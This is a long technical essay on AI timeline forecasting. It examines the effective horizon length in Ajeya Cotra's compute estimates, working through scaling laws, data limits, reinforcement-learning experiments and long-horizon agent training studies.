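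Forecasters have drawn opposite conclusions from the gap. Nardo argued that it leaves plenty of room for better algorithms, so progress could be faster than the scaling laws imply. A reader objected that people can know an improvement is possible without knowing how to find it. Another reader, Jacob Cannell, thought that such inefficient learning could not lead to human-level AI. Since then, models that use even more data have learned to write working software, so inefficiency has hindered useful work less than he expected.

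### Will data or compute run short first?

A 2022 forecast of a data shortage set the date too early. Nardo calculated that if usable text ran out at 3.2 trillion tokens, developers who followed the Chinchilla rule would reach the limit in December 2023. Moonshot later trained Kimi K2 on nearly five times that many tokens. Such totals can include repeated or machine-written text, so we can't tell from them how much unused human writing remains.

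Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth factor of 3.3 a year. Under the Chinchilla rule, data must grow as the square root of compute, so at that rate developers would need about 1.8 times as much data each year. People do not write 80 percent more each year, so developers who train on human text should eventually run short of it before they run short of compute.

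For a model as large as Cotra's, compute is in shorter supply than text today. Training it would take 6e15 tokens, about 390 times as many as Kimi K2 used, and 1.1e31 FLOP, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A one-gigawatt data centre of Rubin chips, with a peak speed of 1.6e21 FLOP/s, would need more than 200 years, so finishing in 100 days would take about 780 such data centres. But if computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would rise 780-fold in under six years, while the supply of human text would not grow that much in that time.

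Making a model larger can only partly make up for a shortage of text. By Nardo's constants, even unlimited size would reduce the number of tokens Chinchilla needed by only about three-quarters. Developers can instead use compute to produce new data where a computer can generate the experience and check the result cheaply. OpenAI Five got its 7,000 years of Dota by playing against itself, and a model can write programs and learn from whether they pass their tests. This is much harder for work such as running a company, where the result of a decision may take a year to appear.

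## Choosing a training horizon length

The effective horizon length, H, is the amount of experience that goes into each data point. A scaling law for data gives the number of data points a model needs but not H. For Cotra's central model, which needs 6.5e14 data points, raising H from one subjective second to one subjective year increases training compute from 6.5e30 to about 2e38 FLOP. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

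### What H measures

Suppose a developer makes a slight change to a model's parameters and wants to know whether it helped. H is the amount of data that the model must process, on average, before the developer can tell with a given level of confidence. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a blog post about forecasting methods, quotes Cotra's full definition and her list of things that can make H longer:

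- The model rarely finds out whether it truly succeeded.
- Quicker substitutes for the true measure of success are noisy or biased.
- The consequences of an action take a long time to play out, or depend partly on chance.
- Some situations are very rare but matter a lot to performance.

Next-word prediction has one of the shortest horizons, about a second or less, because every word provides feedback. Cotra starts her range of horizon lengths at one second.

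A customer service call has a somewhat longer horizon. Cotra describes how a developer might automate such calls. The developer trains a language model on internet text, then trains it further to predict human agents' replies in recorded calls. Next, the developer connects the model to live calls through software that converts between speech and text. Finally, customers or supervisors rate the calls, and reinforcement learning makes highly rated behaviour more likely.

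Only the ratings measure how well a whole call went. Calls often last a few minutes, so a cautious estimate of H would also be a few minutes. Cotra expected H to be much shorter, because much of the training goes into learning to write sensible English, and the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 data points take one second each and the other is a rated five-minute call. The average is then (999 × 1 + 1 × 300) ÷ 1,000, or about 1.3 seconds.

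Running a company has one of the longer horizons. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* contrasts it with balancing a pole on one's hand, which gives feedback in less than a second. By that comparison, the horizon for running a company could be up to eight orders of magnitude longer. However, the post argues that much of what people learn about running a company comes from faster feedback. Nobody knows how to split the job into faster and slower parts, or how much each part matters.

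### Units, confidence and noise

Readers of Cotra's draft asked what units H is in, because the definition describes an amount of data while the formula requires subjective seconds. Text can be converted to subjective time using reading speed, which makes a thousand words about five subjective minutes. Pictures and sensor readings have no agreed conversion rate, so H is harder to estimate for a robot than for a chatbot.

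H also depends on the "given level of confidence." One word is rarely enough to show which of two nearly identical models is better, and a developer who wants to be more certain needs more data for any task. The scaling laws treat each token as one data point, however much it reveals, so an estimator who takes K from them should set H for next-word prediction to the time one token takes, and set H for other tasks relative to that. Using a stricter standard for H with the same K would count the extra data twice.

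In her interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra distinguished a long horizon from noisy feedback. An image classifier that gets feedback on only half its guesses needs more images, but it can process them all at once because no guess depends on an earlier one. A robot making coffee gets a perfectly clear result, but only after it has walked to the kitchen, started the pot, waited and poured. More data makes up for the classifier's noisy feedback, but the robot gets feedback sooner only if the developer rewards intermediate steps, such as reaching the kitchen.

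She was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as the ones behind the scaling laws, but not that their horizons would stay the same. By her account, horizons had grown from about 7 seconds of future rewards for models that played Atari games in 2015 to 5–10 minutes for those that played Dota and StarCraft by 2020.

Those figures are reward horizons, the period over which a reinforcement learning algorithm credits an action for later rewards. A reward horizon is a setting that the developer chooses, and it is only a rough guide to H. Two similar terms can also cause confusion:

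- METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a finished system can complete, by the time they take people. A model can do well on this measure even if most of its training had an H of about a second.
- *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses "effective horizon" for a measure of how hard an environment is for reinforcement learning.

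### Does doubling the horizon double the data?

Cotra assumed that if H doubles, the total experience needed for training doubles too. One reader of the draft saw no reason for the relationship to be linear and suggested it might be exponential or logarithmic. Cotra agreed that this uncertainty was important. She expected the experience needed to double in simple artificial cases, such as a video game with a blank screen inserted after every normal frame, because the model would have to process twice as many frames to learn the same things.

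A blank screen adds time without adding decisions, but a longer real task usually has more steps at which the model can fail. Suppose a model gets each step right half the time and receives a reward only if every step is right. It will complete a 10-step task about once in 1,000 attempts and a 20-step task about once in a million, and without successes it has almost nothing to learn from.

*h1* (2025), a paper on training language models for longer tasks, derives this result more generally. If a model trains only on the full task, the number of attempts needed for each useful update grows exponentially with the number of steps. With a curriculum, the model starts with short tasks and moves to longer ones once it is reliable. A model that gets 96.6 percent of steps right completes about half of all 20-step tasks. To complete half of all 40-step tasks, it must halve its error rate, getting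 98.3 percent of steps right. Under fairly mild assumptions, the data needed with a curriculum grows only as a power of the task's length.

Strictly speaking, these results do not contradict Cotra, because her definition of H covers rare rewards and noise as well as waiting time. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), which reports experiments on how horizon affects data requirements, describes her H as proportional to the data needed. But if H is proportional to data by definition, it cannot be found by timing the task. A 20-minute task could have an H much longer than 20 minutes if the model almost never succeeds, or much shorter if the model gets useful feedback along the way.

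### The same job can have different horizons

A developer can shorten H by rewarding intermediate steps or by starting from a model that already has some of the skills. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* concludes that basing H on a job's natural feedback, without accounting for such techniques, will overestimate the compute needed for training. It suggests dividing training into phases, such as next-word prediction followed by reinforcement learning, and estimating H and the compute separately for each. Even with this approach, it describes H as too hard to measure for precise forecasts.

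Treating H as a feature of the training creates another problem. Cotra takes F and P from the brain, so H is the main factor left to distinguish hard tasks from easy ones. If a developer trains both a document summariser and a personal assistant mostly on next-word prediction, the formula gives nearly the same compute estimate for both, although the assistant's job is harder. Anyone using the formula would then have to represent the difference another way, for example by assuming a larger model.

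H is a poor measure of difficulty. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, points out that working through a list can be simple but take many steps, while a hard reasoning problem may take very few. The compute needed to train an agent depends directly on the number of steps.

### The case for long horizons

Cotra thought that models with short horizons could do a lot of useful work. She expected them to automate, or make much more efficient, over 5 percent of the work people do, including telemarketing, booking appointments and routine programming. Her argument for a longer horizon concerns what a model would need in order to transform the economy:

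1. A transformative model must make the economy grow about ten times as fast. To do that, it must either take over a wide range of jobs or greatly speed up scientific research. Both involve learning things that were not in its training data, about as efficiently as people do.
2. Gradient-based training learns far less efficiently than people. It has not improved dramatically in decades of use, so researchers are unlikely to design an equally efficient learning method by hand.
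3. They may instead have to use meta-learning. In meta-learning, ordinary training searches for a model that has its own, better way of learning.
4. To tell which of two models learns better, a developer has to let both of them learn something. If the skill takes months to learn, one data point takes months.

Cotra based her default horizon for learning to learn on evolution. Bees, mice, crows and dogs can all learn things their ancestors never had to do, and dogs can spend months learning to guide blind people or find drugs. Cotra inferred that natural selection had improved animals' ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations. Most of those generations probably lasted several months or years, so she chose a horizon of that length. She used only the length of evolution's feedback loop, which is one generation, not the total computation of all the animals that ever lived.

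In this kind of training, a developer might put many copies of a model in a simulated world, let them compete and cooperate for several subjective years, and then compare their scores. A model could also spend a few subjective years trying to write a novel or prove a theorem before a person judges the result.

Training with a horizon of one subjective year would be slow as well as expensive. Cotra told Filan that developers can often process 100,000 data points at once, so that 100 million data points require only 1,000 consecutive updates. With each data point taking a subjective year, those updates would take 1,000 subjective years. A model running 10 times as fast as a person would need a century, and one running 600 times as fast, the advertised speed of gpt-oss-120b, would need 20 months.

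The AI Futures Project makes a related argument about practice. People learn from relationships, hobbies and term papers, and they also have whatever evolution built into them. A model that needed a billion examples could not get them from ten-hour video games, because it would have to play for ten billion hours.

One weakness of the argument from generation times is that developers can test learning directly. Natural selection acted only through the number of offspring that survived, so its feedback took a generation. A developer can, for instance, give two models the same unfamiliar puzzle and compare their progress after an hour. Generation times therefore show that generation-long feedback can produce good learners, but not that feedback has to be that slow. Cotra herself called them a "naive" default and thought the true horizon could be much shorter.

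She later questioned the first step of the argument too, in *two year update on my personal ai timelines*. She had seen little evidence that meta-learning needed less compute than she had thought, but had come to doubt that the first transformative models would need meta-learning at all. Automating most AI research might be enough to speed up progress manyfold, and coding models could do that without learning efficiently if the work stayed close to what they had seen in training. Models that learn more efficiently could come later.

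### The case for short horizons

A developer may be able to train a model with faster feedback even for a job whose results take a long time to appear. One way is imitation, in which the model learns to act as an expert would at each moment. Another is to have people reward actions they expect to turn out well. Parents do this when they praise children for brushing their teeth, long before the children could notice any benefit.

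Human judgements are expensive, but a developer may need only a small number of them to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would approve of an action. If recognising good work takes a much smaller model than doing it, the reward model needs relatively little data and can then score far more of the main model's attempts than people did. This method is limited by how well people can judge. If they often approve business plans that fail two years later, the feedback is quick but biased, and the developer may have to wait for the actual results.

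A long decision can also consist of short steps. For example, an owner might sell a company because the offer is good, and judge the offer good because the company would need many more users to be worth that much. A developer could train a model to carry out such steps, have it combine thousands of them to reach a decision, and then train it to reach the same decision directly. DeepMind used a version of this method to train AlphaZero to play Go and chess. AlphaZero searched through many possible moves, and its network then learned to predict the result of the search.

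Some skills may carry over from short tasks to long ones. Cotra expected that a large model trained on sums with more and more digits would eventually learn the rules of arithmetic and apply them to numbers of any length. People must have some such ability, because they make plans that extend beyond a single generation, and natural selection had little chance to favor planning that far ahead.

Other long-horizon skills may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. In Cotra's illustration, a simulated creature must learn to control a complicated body, and it gets a reward only if it walks left for 10,000 time steps. Learning to walk takes a great deal of data with a horizon of about one step. Learning to go left takes very little data, though each example lasts 10,000 steps. If walking takes N data points and direction takes M, the average horizon is:

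(N × 1 + M × 10,000) ÷ (N + M)

With N at 1 million and M at 10, this comes to 1.1 steps.

OpenAI Five, the program that defeated human players at Dota, may be a real example. Cotra says in her report that it learned with a horizon of about 2 minutes, although a typical game takes about 20. (She later gave Filan a figure of 5 to 10 minutes for Dota and StarCraft together, which is hard to reconcile with 2 minutes.) The program's excellent fast-paced fighting made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game. A model can therefore win a long game with a fairly short horizon, but its long-term skills may remain weaker, which would matter more in a job that depended on strategy.

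Many jobs also divide into shorter pieces. A venture capitalist studies one company after another, and lawyers, doctors and security experts do much of their work in separate cases that take hours or days. Even when the outcome takes longer, the model may not have to run the whole time. Suppose the model runs for an hour to choose an investment, and a simulated market then runs for a year. If the simulation uses little compute compared with the model, training takes about as much compute as it would with a one-hour horizon.

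Cotra thought developers could combine these methods but would need time to build the tools and experience, so she considered it more plausible that they could cut horizons to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* also leans towards short horizons, because researchers had already turned many long-horizon tasks into short-horizon ones. The case for short horizons is better supported. Several of the methods had worked on real systems by 2020, while the case for long horizons relies on an analogy with evolution and an assumption about what a transformative model must be able to do.

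### When training mixes horizons

Most training involves skills with different horizons. StarCraft players use reflexes constantly, tactics several times a game and strategy over the whole game. Similarly, a language model learns grammar from neighbouring words but needs many pages of a novel to learn to keep characters consistent.

Researchers gave Cotra different predictions about how such skills would average out. Some expected next-word prediction to teach nearly everything, with little extra training needed for longer tasks, so H would stay near a second. Others thought a substantial share of the data would have to come from long tasks. If 1 percent of data points take a year each, H is at least 1 percent of a year, or almost four days, however short the rest are. Cotra began her investigation closer to the second group's view and ended it very uncertain.

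She also tried a compromise in which data becomes rarer as its horizon grows. A share q of the data points takes one second each. Of the remainder, a share q takes 10 seconds, and so on up to 1e8 seconds. Whatever is left at the end takes 1e9 seconds, or about 32 years. The share with a horizon of 10^n seconds is therefore q × (1 − q)^n, and the average is:

**H = q × [1 + 10(1 − q) + 100(1 − q)² + … + 1e8(1 − q)⁸] + 1e9(1 − q)⁹**

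With q at 0.2:

- horizons up to 1e8 seconds: 0.2 × (1 + 8 + 64 + … + 8⁸) = about 3.8 million seconds
- the remainder: 0.8⁹ × 1e9 = about 134 million seconds
- total: 138 million seconds, or about 4.4 years

With q at 0.8:

- horizons up to 1e8 seconds: 0.8 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁸) = about 409 seconds
- the remainder: 0.2⁹ × 1e9 = 512 seconds
- total: 921 seconds, or about 15 minutes

Two more values show how quickly the answer changes:

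| q | Data points that take 32 years | H | Training FLOP, with 6.5e14 data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 1 in 7 | 4.4 years | 9e38 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 512 | 25 days | 1e37 |
| 0.8 | about 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes | 6e33 |
| 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 9 seconds | 6e31 |

At q = 0.9, each longer horizon has a tenth as many data points but lasts ten times as long, so every horizon contributes equally to the total duration. At any lower q, the longer horizons contribute more. At q = 0.8, only one in two million data points has a 32-year horizon, yet these account for more than half of the total duration. A model that needed 6.5e14 data points would still need more than 300 million with a 32-year horizon.

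H also depends on the longest horizon allowed. Capping it at 1e8 seconds, or about three years, cuts H from 4.4 years to 200 days when q is 0.2, and from 15 minutes to 8 when q is 0.8. Nobody has measured q, so the model does not determine which horizon is right. Under this model, people who agree that most training data will be short can still disagree about the compute needed by several orders of magnitude.

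An estimator who uses a breakdown of developers' training should check whether the percentages are shares of data points or of compute. In 2025, the AI Futures Project guessed that training was about 90 percent next-word prediction, 9 percent simple programming problems and short essays, and 1 percent everything else. Suppose these take one second, five minutes and one hour per data point. If the percentages are shares of data points, H is 0.9 × 1 + 0.09 × 300 + 0.01 × 3,600, or about 64 seconds.

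If the percentages are shares of compute, a million seconds of training would contain 900,000 one-second data points, 300 that take five minutes and about 3 that take an hour. Dividing a million seconds by the total number of data points gives an H of only 1.1 seconds. The two readings of the same percentages therefore give values of H that differ by a factor of nearly 60.

### The three estimates

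Since Cotra could not choose a single value for H, she made three estimates. Each covers three orders of magnitude and treats every tenfold step as equally likely, so its median is the square root of the product of its endpoints. For the short range, 1 to 1,000 seconds, the median is about 32 seconds.

At 6.5e30 FLOP for every second of horizon, the totals are:

| Range | Lowest and highest H | Median H | Simple multiplication, FLOP | Cotra's median, FLOP |
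|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2e32 | 1e31 |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 2e35 | 3e34 |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2e38 | 1e38 |

Simple multiplication gives estimates about 20 times higher than Cotra's median for the short range, 7 times higher for the medium range and twice as high for the long range. Part of the difference probably comes from the number of data points, because Cotra's medians combine a range of values for each input. A comment on *two year update on my personal ai timelines* puts the median requirement in Cotra's report at 22 trillion data points, about 30 times fewer than the 6.5e14 used in the multiplication. Using the lower number reduces the short estimate to 7e30 FLOP, close to Cotra's 1e31, but it also reduces the other two to 7e33 and 7e36, well below her medians.

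No single number of data points can reproduce all three medians, because the median horizon rises by a factor of 1,000 from each range to the next, while the published totals rise by factors of about 3,000. Rounding may explain the difference. If the model's actual results were near 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37, they would be 1,000 times apart, and each would be within a factor of about three of Cotra's published figure. Those results would imply roughly 1e14 data points. This is only a reconstruction, since Cotra's text does not explain the difference.

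The report also misprints the lower end of the long range as 8.8 hours, which is the median of the medium range. The lower end should be 1 million seconds, or about 12 days. Only that value makes the long range as wide as the other two and gives it a median of one year. Using the printed 8.8 hours would lower the median to 65 days and the training estimate by a factor of almost six. When Cotra posted the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its numbers were still in flux and that it might contain errors.

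Epoch AI's summary gives the correct long range, but its median is 1e32 instead of 1e31 for the short estimate and 1e37 instead of 1e38 for the long one. Both medians are also within about a factor of three of the evenly spaced series, so Epoch may have rounded the same results in the other direction. The summary also swaps two of the weights in Cotra's report, giving the short range 15 percent and the long range 20 percent. Reproducing her forecast requires the report's weights.

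These discrepancies matter less than the choice of range, which changes the total by six or seven orders of magnitude. Cotra considered the medium range most likely. She started from a horizon of several months and expected imitation, human feedback and the other shortcuts to shorten it by two or three orders of magnitude, to somewhere between hours and days. Reaching the short range would require shortening it by five or six orders of magnitude.

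## Do longer horizons raise training cost?

Cotra assumed that the experience a model needs grows in proportion to the horizon length H, so moving from a horizon of one subjective second to one subjective year would multiply training compute by about 30 million. The true increase could be smaller if some of the learning does not depend on the horizon, or larger because a model rarely succeeds at a long task by chance. Experiments since 2020 have found both effects, though only on games and on tasks that take hours at most.

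### A task with an adjustable horizon

Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman ran the most direct test in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. They designed a task whose horizon they could change while keeping everything else the same. At each step, the model labeled a random handwritten digit from the standard MNIST dataset, earning a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The reward was immediate and no digit depended on an earlier one, so the task's natural horizon was a single step.

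The researchers then made the learning algorithm act as if the horizon were longer. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually credit an action with the rewards that follow it, and give less weight to later ones. A reward that arrives k steps later gets the weight γ^k, where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. They set

**γ = 1 − 2 ÷ (h + 1)**

and varied h, the reward horizon in steps, from 1 to 256. At h = 1, γ is 0, and the algorithm credits each label only with its own reward. At h = 256, γ is 0.992, and each label also gets credit or blame for hundreds of later labels that it did not affect.

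These later rewards only add noise. If rewards are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of their weighted sum is:

σ² × (γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) = σ² × γ² ÷ (1 − γ²)

Since γ is the same as (h − 1) ÷ (h + 1), this works out to:

(σ² ÷ 4) × (h + 1/h − 2)

The noise is zero at h = 1 and grows almost in a straight line once h is large. It carries over to the gradient, the direction in which the algorithm moves the model's parameters. Hilton and colleagues showed that the variance of the gradient is approximately

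**Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)**

where Σ is the noise that the task would have at any horizon and Π is the noise from crediting the wrong actions. Neither depends on h.

A developer can cancel extra noise by averaging over more examples. If the variance doubles, twice as many examples per update bring it back to where it was. The theory therefore predicts that

**samples needed = A + B × h**

where A and B depend on the model and on how well it has to perform. A sample here is one step of experience, so this total corresponds to H times the number of data points in Cotra's formula.

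To test the prediction, the researchers counted how many digits their models had to see before labelling 99 percent correctly. The counts closely fit a straight line, though the fit was worse for larger models and short horizons. At the shortest horizons, the models needed slightly fewer samples as h rose, which the researchers attributed to poorly tuned settings.

If the constant A is 1,000 times B, raising h from 1 to 1,000 only doubles the samples needed, but raising it from 1,000 to 1 million multiplies them by 500. Under Cotra's assumption, each increase would multiply the samples needed by 1,000.

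### From digits to Dota

Hilton and colleagues also trained models on three simple video games and a one-on-one version of Dota 2. In each, the best model size grew as a power of compute, with exponents between about 0.4 and 0.8, which correspond to Cotra's α falling from 1.5 to 0.25. The researchers warned against taking the exponents literally and thought that careful measurement might give 0.5 for every task, which would make α equal to 1, as in the Chinchilla rule.

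The amount of training varied much more. To make the best use of compute, a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota as on the digit task with h = 1. The two tasks had similar exponents, so the difference acts as a multiplier, much as H does in Cotra's formula. For comparison, earlier work on predicting text and images found that small images needed about 20 times as much training as text.

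Hilton and colleagues considered the longer horizon a plausible explanation for the factor of 2,000, but Dota differs from labelling digits in many other ways. A player's choices change what happens next, and a beginner has to discover which actions lead to a reward. Neither is true of the digit task, which also rewards every correct answer. The task therefore measures only one difficulty of a long horizon, the noise from crediting the wrong actions.

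The discount rate also sets only an upper limit on the true horizon. A model trained with h = 256 may spend most of its time learning skills that are rewarded within a few steps. The researchers speculated that the true horizon lengthens during training, as the model masters these skills and moves on to ones with slower feedback.

Hilton told a reader that the results could raise or lower estimates for long horizons, depending on what the reader had expected. The constant term lowers the compute needed relative to simple proportionality, but rare rewards, which the experiment left out, could raise it again. He also saw some support for Cotra's general approach, since reinforcement learning followed power laws similar to those for text and the multiplier varied widely between tasks. The paper notes that the compute needed must eventually grow in proportion to the horizon, but that nobody knows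 whether realistic tasks ever reach that point.

### Can small runs predict large ones?

Cotra's method extends these laws far beyond any experiment. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested the accuracy of such predictions in two games: StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, and Craftax, in which the player fights enemies and explores dungeons. They fitted their laws to runs of 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP and used them to predict the best model size at 1e18 FLOP. The prediction was 31 percent too high for StarPilot and 3 percent too high for Craftax, and in both games a model of the predicted size played almost as well as the best one.

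They then trained one model size per game with 1e19 FLOP, 100 times the largest amount in the fit. Both results were about 80 points below the prediction on a scale like chess ratings, an error of about 11 percentage points in the chance of winning a comparison. The Craftax model still scored 54.0 percent, beating the previous record of 20.6 percent, but it was trained on 135 billion frames of the game instead of 4 billion. The exponents for model size were 0.44 and 0.43, which correspond to an α of about 1.3.

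Although the trend in Craftax was smooth, the larger of two models was ahead at 1e14 FLOP, behind at 3e14 and ahead again at 1e15. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the models first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting when they learned to enter the dungeon, which earned more reward. Replacing one skill with another takes less capacity than keeping both, so the smaller model could keep up, and it had seen more of the game for the same compute.

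The researchers conclude that a single scaling law may not apply to every environment, because the outcome depends on how the rewards interact with what the model has already learned. Their results support extrapolating by a factor of 100 within one game, but not applying an exponent from a game to a job such as running a company. The results also provide little evidence about the effect of horizon length, because every run used a discount rate of 0.999.

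### When success is rare

Many language-model agents get a reward only if they complete a whole task. A common training method has the model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing from the group. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, give the probability of a mixed group, for n attempts that each succeed with probability p:

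**1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If a model completes a task 5 percent of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 34 percent chance of including both successes and failures, and a group of 32 has an 81 percent chance.

In this formula, the cost depends on both task length and the model's skill. The table gives the number of steps needed for at least an 80 percent chance of a mixed group, assuming errors at different steps are independent.

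| Steps in the task | Attempts, if the model gets 90% of steps right | Total steps in those attempts | Total steps, if the model completes the task half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 13 | 260 | 80 |
| 40 | 109 | 4,360 | 160 |
| 80 | about 7,400 | about 590,000 | 320 |

If the model's success rate per step is fixed, training compute grows exponentially with the task's length. If the model instead succeeds in half its attempts at every length, four attempts are always enough, and compute grows in proportion to length. Compute therefore grows proportionally only if the developer can keep the success rate from falling as tasks get longer, for instance with a curriculum.

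Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an existing language model, on large groups of attempts, rewarding only complete success. Its score rose by more than 50 points to 86.9 percent on AppWorld, a test in which an agent writes code to operate everyday apps over dozens of turns. A reward at the end can therefore be enough for tasks of this length, as long as the model sometimes succeeds.

In reinforcement learning theory, the "effective horizon" is roughly how many steps ahead a player must look to find the best next action, if the player judges each possible future by continuing with random moves. It is not the same as Cotra's H. A game that lasts thousands of steps can have an effective horizon of one if the move that looks best under random play is always the right one. With four possible actions at each step, looking 5 steps ahead means comparing 1,024 sequences, and looking 10 steps ahead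 means comparing about a million.

In 155 test environments without randomness, this measure matched the performance of two standard algorithms better than earlier theoretical bounds did. It also predicted how intermediate rewards and pretrained behaviour would affect learning. It counts steps of lookahead instead of subjective seconds, so a forecaster cannot use it as H. But it helps explain why a long task can take less training to learn than a short one.

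### Longer tasks for language models

Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of length by comparing tasks that had the same rules and required the same reasoning but took different numbers of actions. Greater length alone made training severely unstable. The models rarely found a successful sequence of actions, and the training algorithm could not identify which actions had mattered.

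The lay summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes two remedies for long horizons that worked for Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. One lets the model take actions that each combine several steps, and the other divides the goal into subgoals. Models trained on shorter tasks could also often complete longer ones without further training. When that happens, the developer avoids much of the extra compute that training on long tasks would require.

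Other models have generalised less well to longer tasks. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) describes a small model trained on examples of correct actions in 4-step tasks. It completed all the 4-step tasks, but only 25 percent of 8-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. Training directly on the longer tasks helped. The longer tasks also required the model to keep track of more material, so length was not the only difference.

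The same experiments show how imitation can remove the delay in feedback. A set of 800 example actions can come from 200 tasks of 4 steps, 100 of 8 steps or 50 of 16 steps. In all three cases, the model gets the correct action for every step. The paper does not establish that training on 800 actions works equally well at every task length.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* points out that small gains in accuracy at each step can compound into much longer tasks. However, reliability at single steps is not always enough. The experiments in *h1* used a 3-billion-parameter model and chains of school mathematics problems in which each answer fed into the next problem. The model initially solved 83 percent of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 69 percent of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35 percent. Working through a chain evidently took additional skills,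 such as keeping track of earlier results.

The researchers then trained the model in five stages, with chains of one to five problems. Each stage had 200 examples and 200 training steps. Accuracy on four-problem chains rose from 6.7 to 18.8 percent, and on five-problem chains from 3.6 to 9.8 percent. Training only on the longest chains did not improve accuracy on long chains, and neither did training on a random mix of all five lengths with the same total compute.

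The random mix and the staged training had a similar average horizon, but only the staged training worked. Cotra's formula uses only the average, so it would predict about the same training cost for both. The order of short and long tasks in training can evidently matter as much as their proportions.

The straight line from the digit task also may not apply to language models. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) traces instability in long-horizon training to noisy gradients, which fits the theory. But *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit, points out that as well as the horizon, the noise depends on the sequences of actions a model tends to produce, how those actions relate to one another, and the baseline the algorithm compares each reward with. Tasks of the same length can therefore need very different amounts of data.

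### How much of a long task does a model need?

A model may not need to train on the full length of long tasks to learn to complete them. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger one on command-line tasks. They cut off the stronger model's transcripts at different lengths and gave the trained model eight attempts at each test task.

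| Tokens kept from each transcript | Training time, hours | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | 24 |
| 8,000 | 22 | 25 |
| 12,000 | 35 | 29 |
| 16,000 | 51 | 26 |

Quadrupling the limit made training take five times as long, slightly more than proportional, but the model solved the most tasks with a limit of 12,000 tokens. With the longest transcripts, it tended to keep working when it should have stopped. The researchers got better results by training on the beginnings of all the transcripts, then on half of the longer continuations, chosen by the probability the partly trained model assigned to them. This took 23 percent less time than training on everything up to 16,000 tokens and raised successful attempts from 110 to 122.

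*Elastic Horizon* reports a similar limit for reinforcement learning. Allowing an agent more interactions raised its success rate at first, but the rate then levelled off while compute kept rising in proportion to the number of interactions. Adjusting the maximum number of interactions to the length of recent successful attempts reduced the tokens used per training step by up to 25 percent.

When tasks are much longer, developers have to train on parts of them. An AI agent can take more than 12 hours to reproduce the results of a research paper. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) considered this too long for reinforcement learning on the whole task. They first trained a model to imitate a stronger model's work, divided into overlapping pieces, and then used reinforcement learning with a time limit extended in stages. Imitation raised the model's score on a test of reproducing papers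 from 38.6 to 55.9 percent, and reinforcement learning added another 6.7 percentage points.

Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating a stronger model. The training cost looks low partly because another developer had already paid to train that model. A forecaster estimating the cost of the first transformative model cannot count on this saving, since no stronger model would exist to copy.

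### How much a long attempt teaches

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much a model can learn per token from next-word prediction and from reinforcement learning. When predicting text, a model can learn up to 16 bits of information from each token early in training and about 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning on a task that ends only in success or failure, it can learn at most one bit per attempt, however many tokens the attempt takes.

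| Training | Tokens per result | Subjective time per result | Maximum bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction, later in training | 1 | 0.2 seconds | about 3 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 10,000 | 33 minutes | 0.0001 |
| Reinforcement learning on long software tasks | 1 million | 2.3 days | 0.000001 |

The subjective times assume five tokens per subjective second. At that rate, the feedback delay in some reinforcement learning already falls within Cotra's medium range of 17 minutes to 12 days.

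An attempt provides a full bit of information only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds 5 percent of the time, an attempt provides 0.29 bits on average. If a skill takes a fixed number of bits to learn and the success rate stays the same, the total experience needed is proportional to the length of an attempt, as Cotra assumed.

Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits and that a model may not learn everything it could. Partial credit can also provide more than one bit. Some bits are more useful than others. Whether a program works matters more to a programming model than the exact wording of a hasty online comment. The comparison is therefore a better guide to how feedback becomes sparser on long tasks than to what a model will eventually be able to do.

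Long attempts might also make performance improve more slowly as developers scale up reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more compute at answering time typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. A shortage of information could explain such slow growth only if it got worse during training, because a constant shortage would multiply the compute needed for every level of performance by the same factor.

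Attempts that get longer as training proceeds would have that effect. If their length grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, four times the compute yields only twice as many results. In a discussion of the estimate, Ord agreed that the decline in information could explain only part of the slow growth.

### Savings from pretraining

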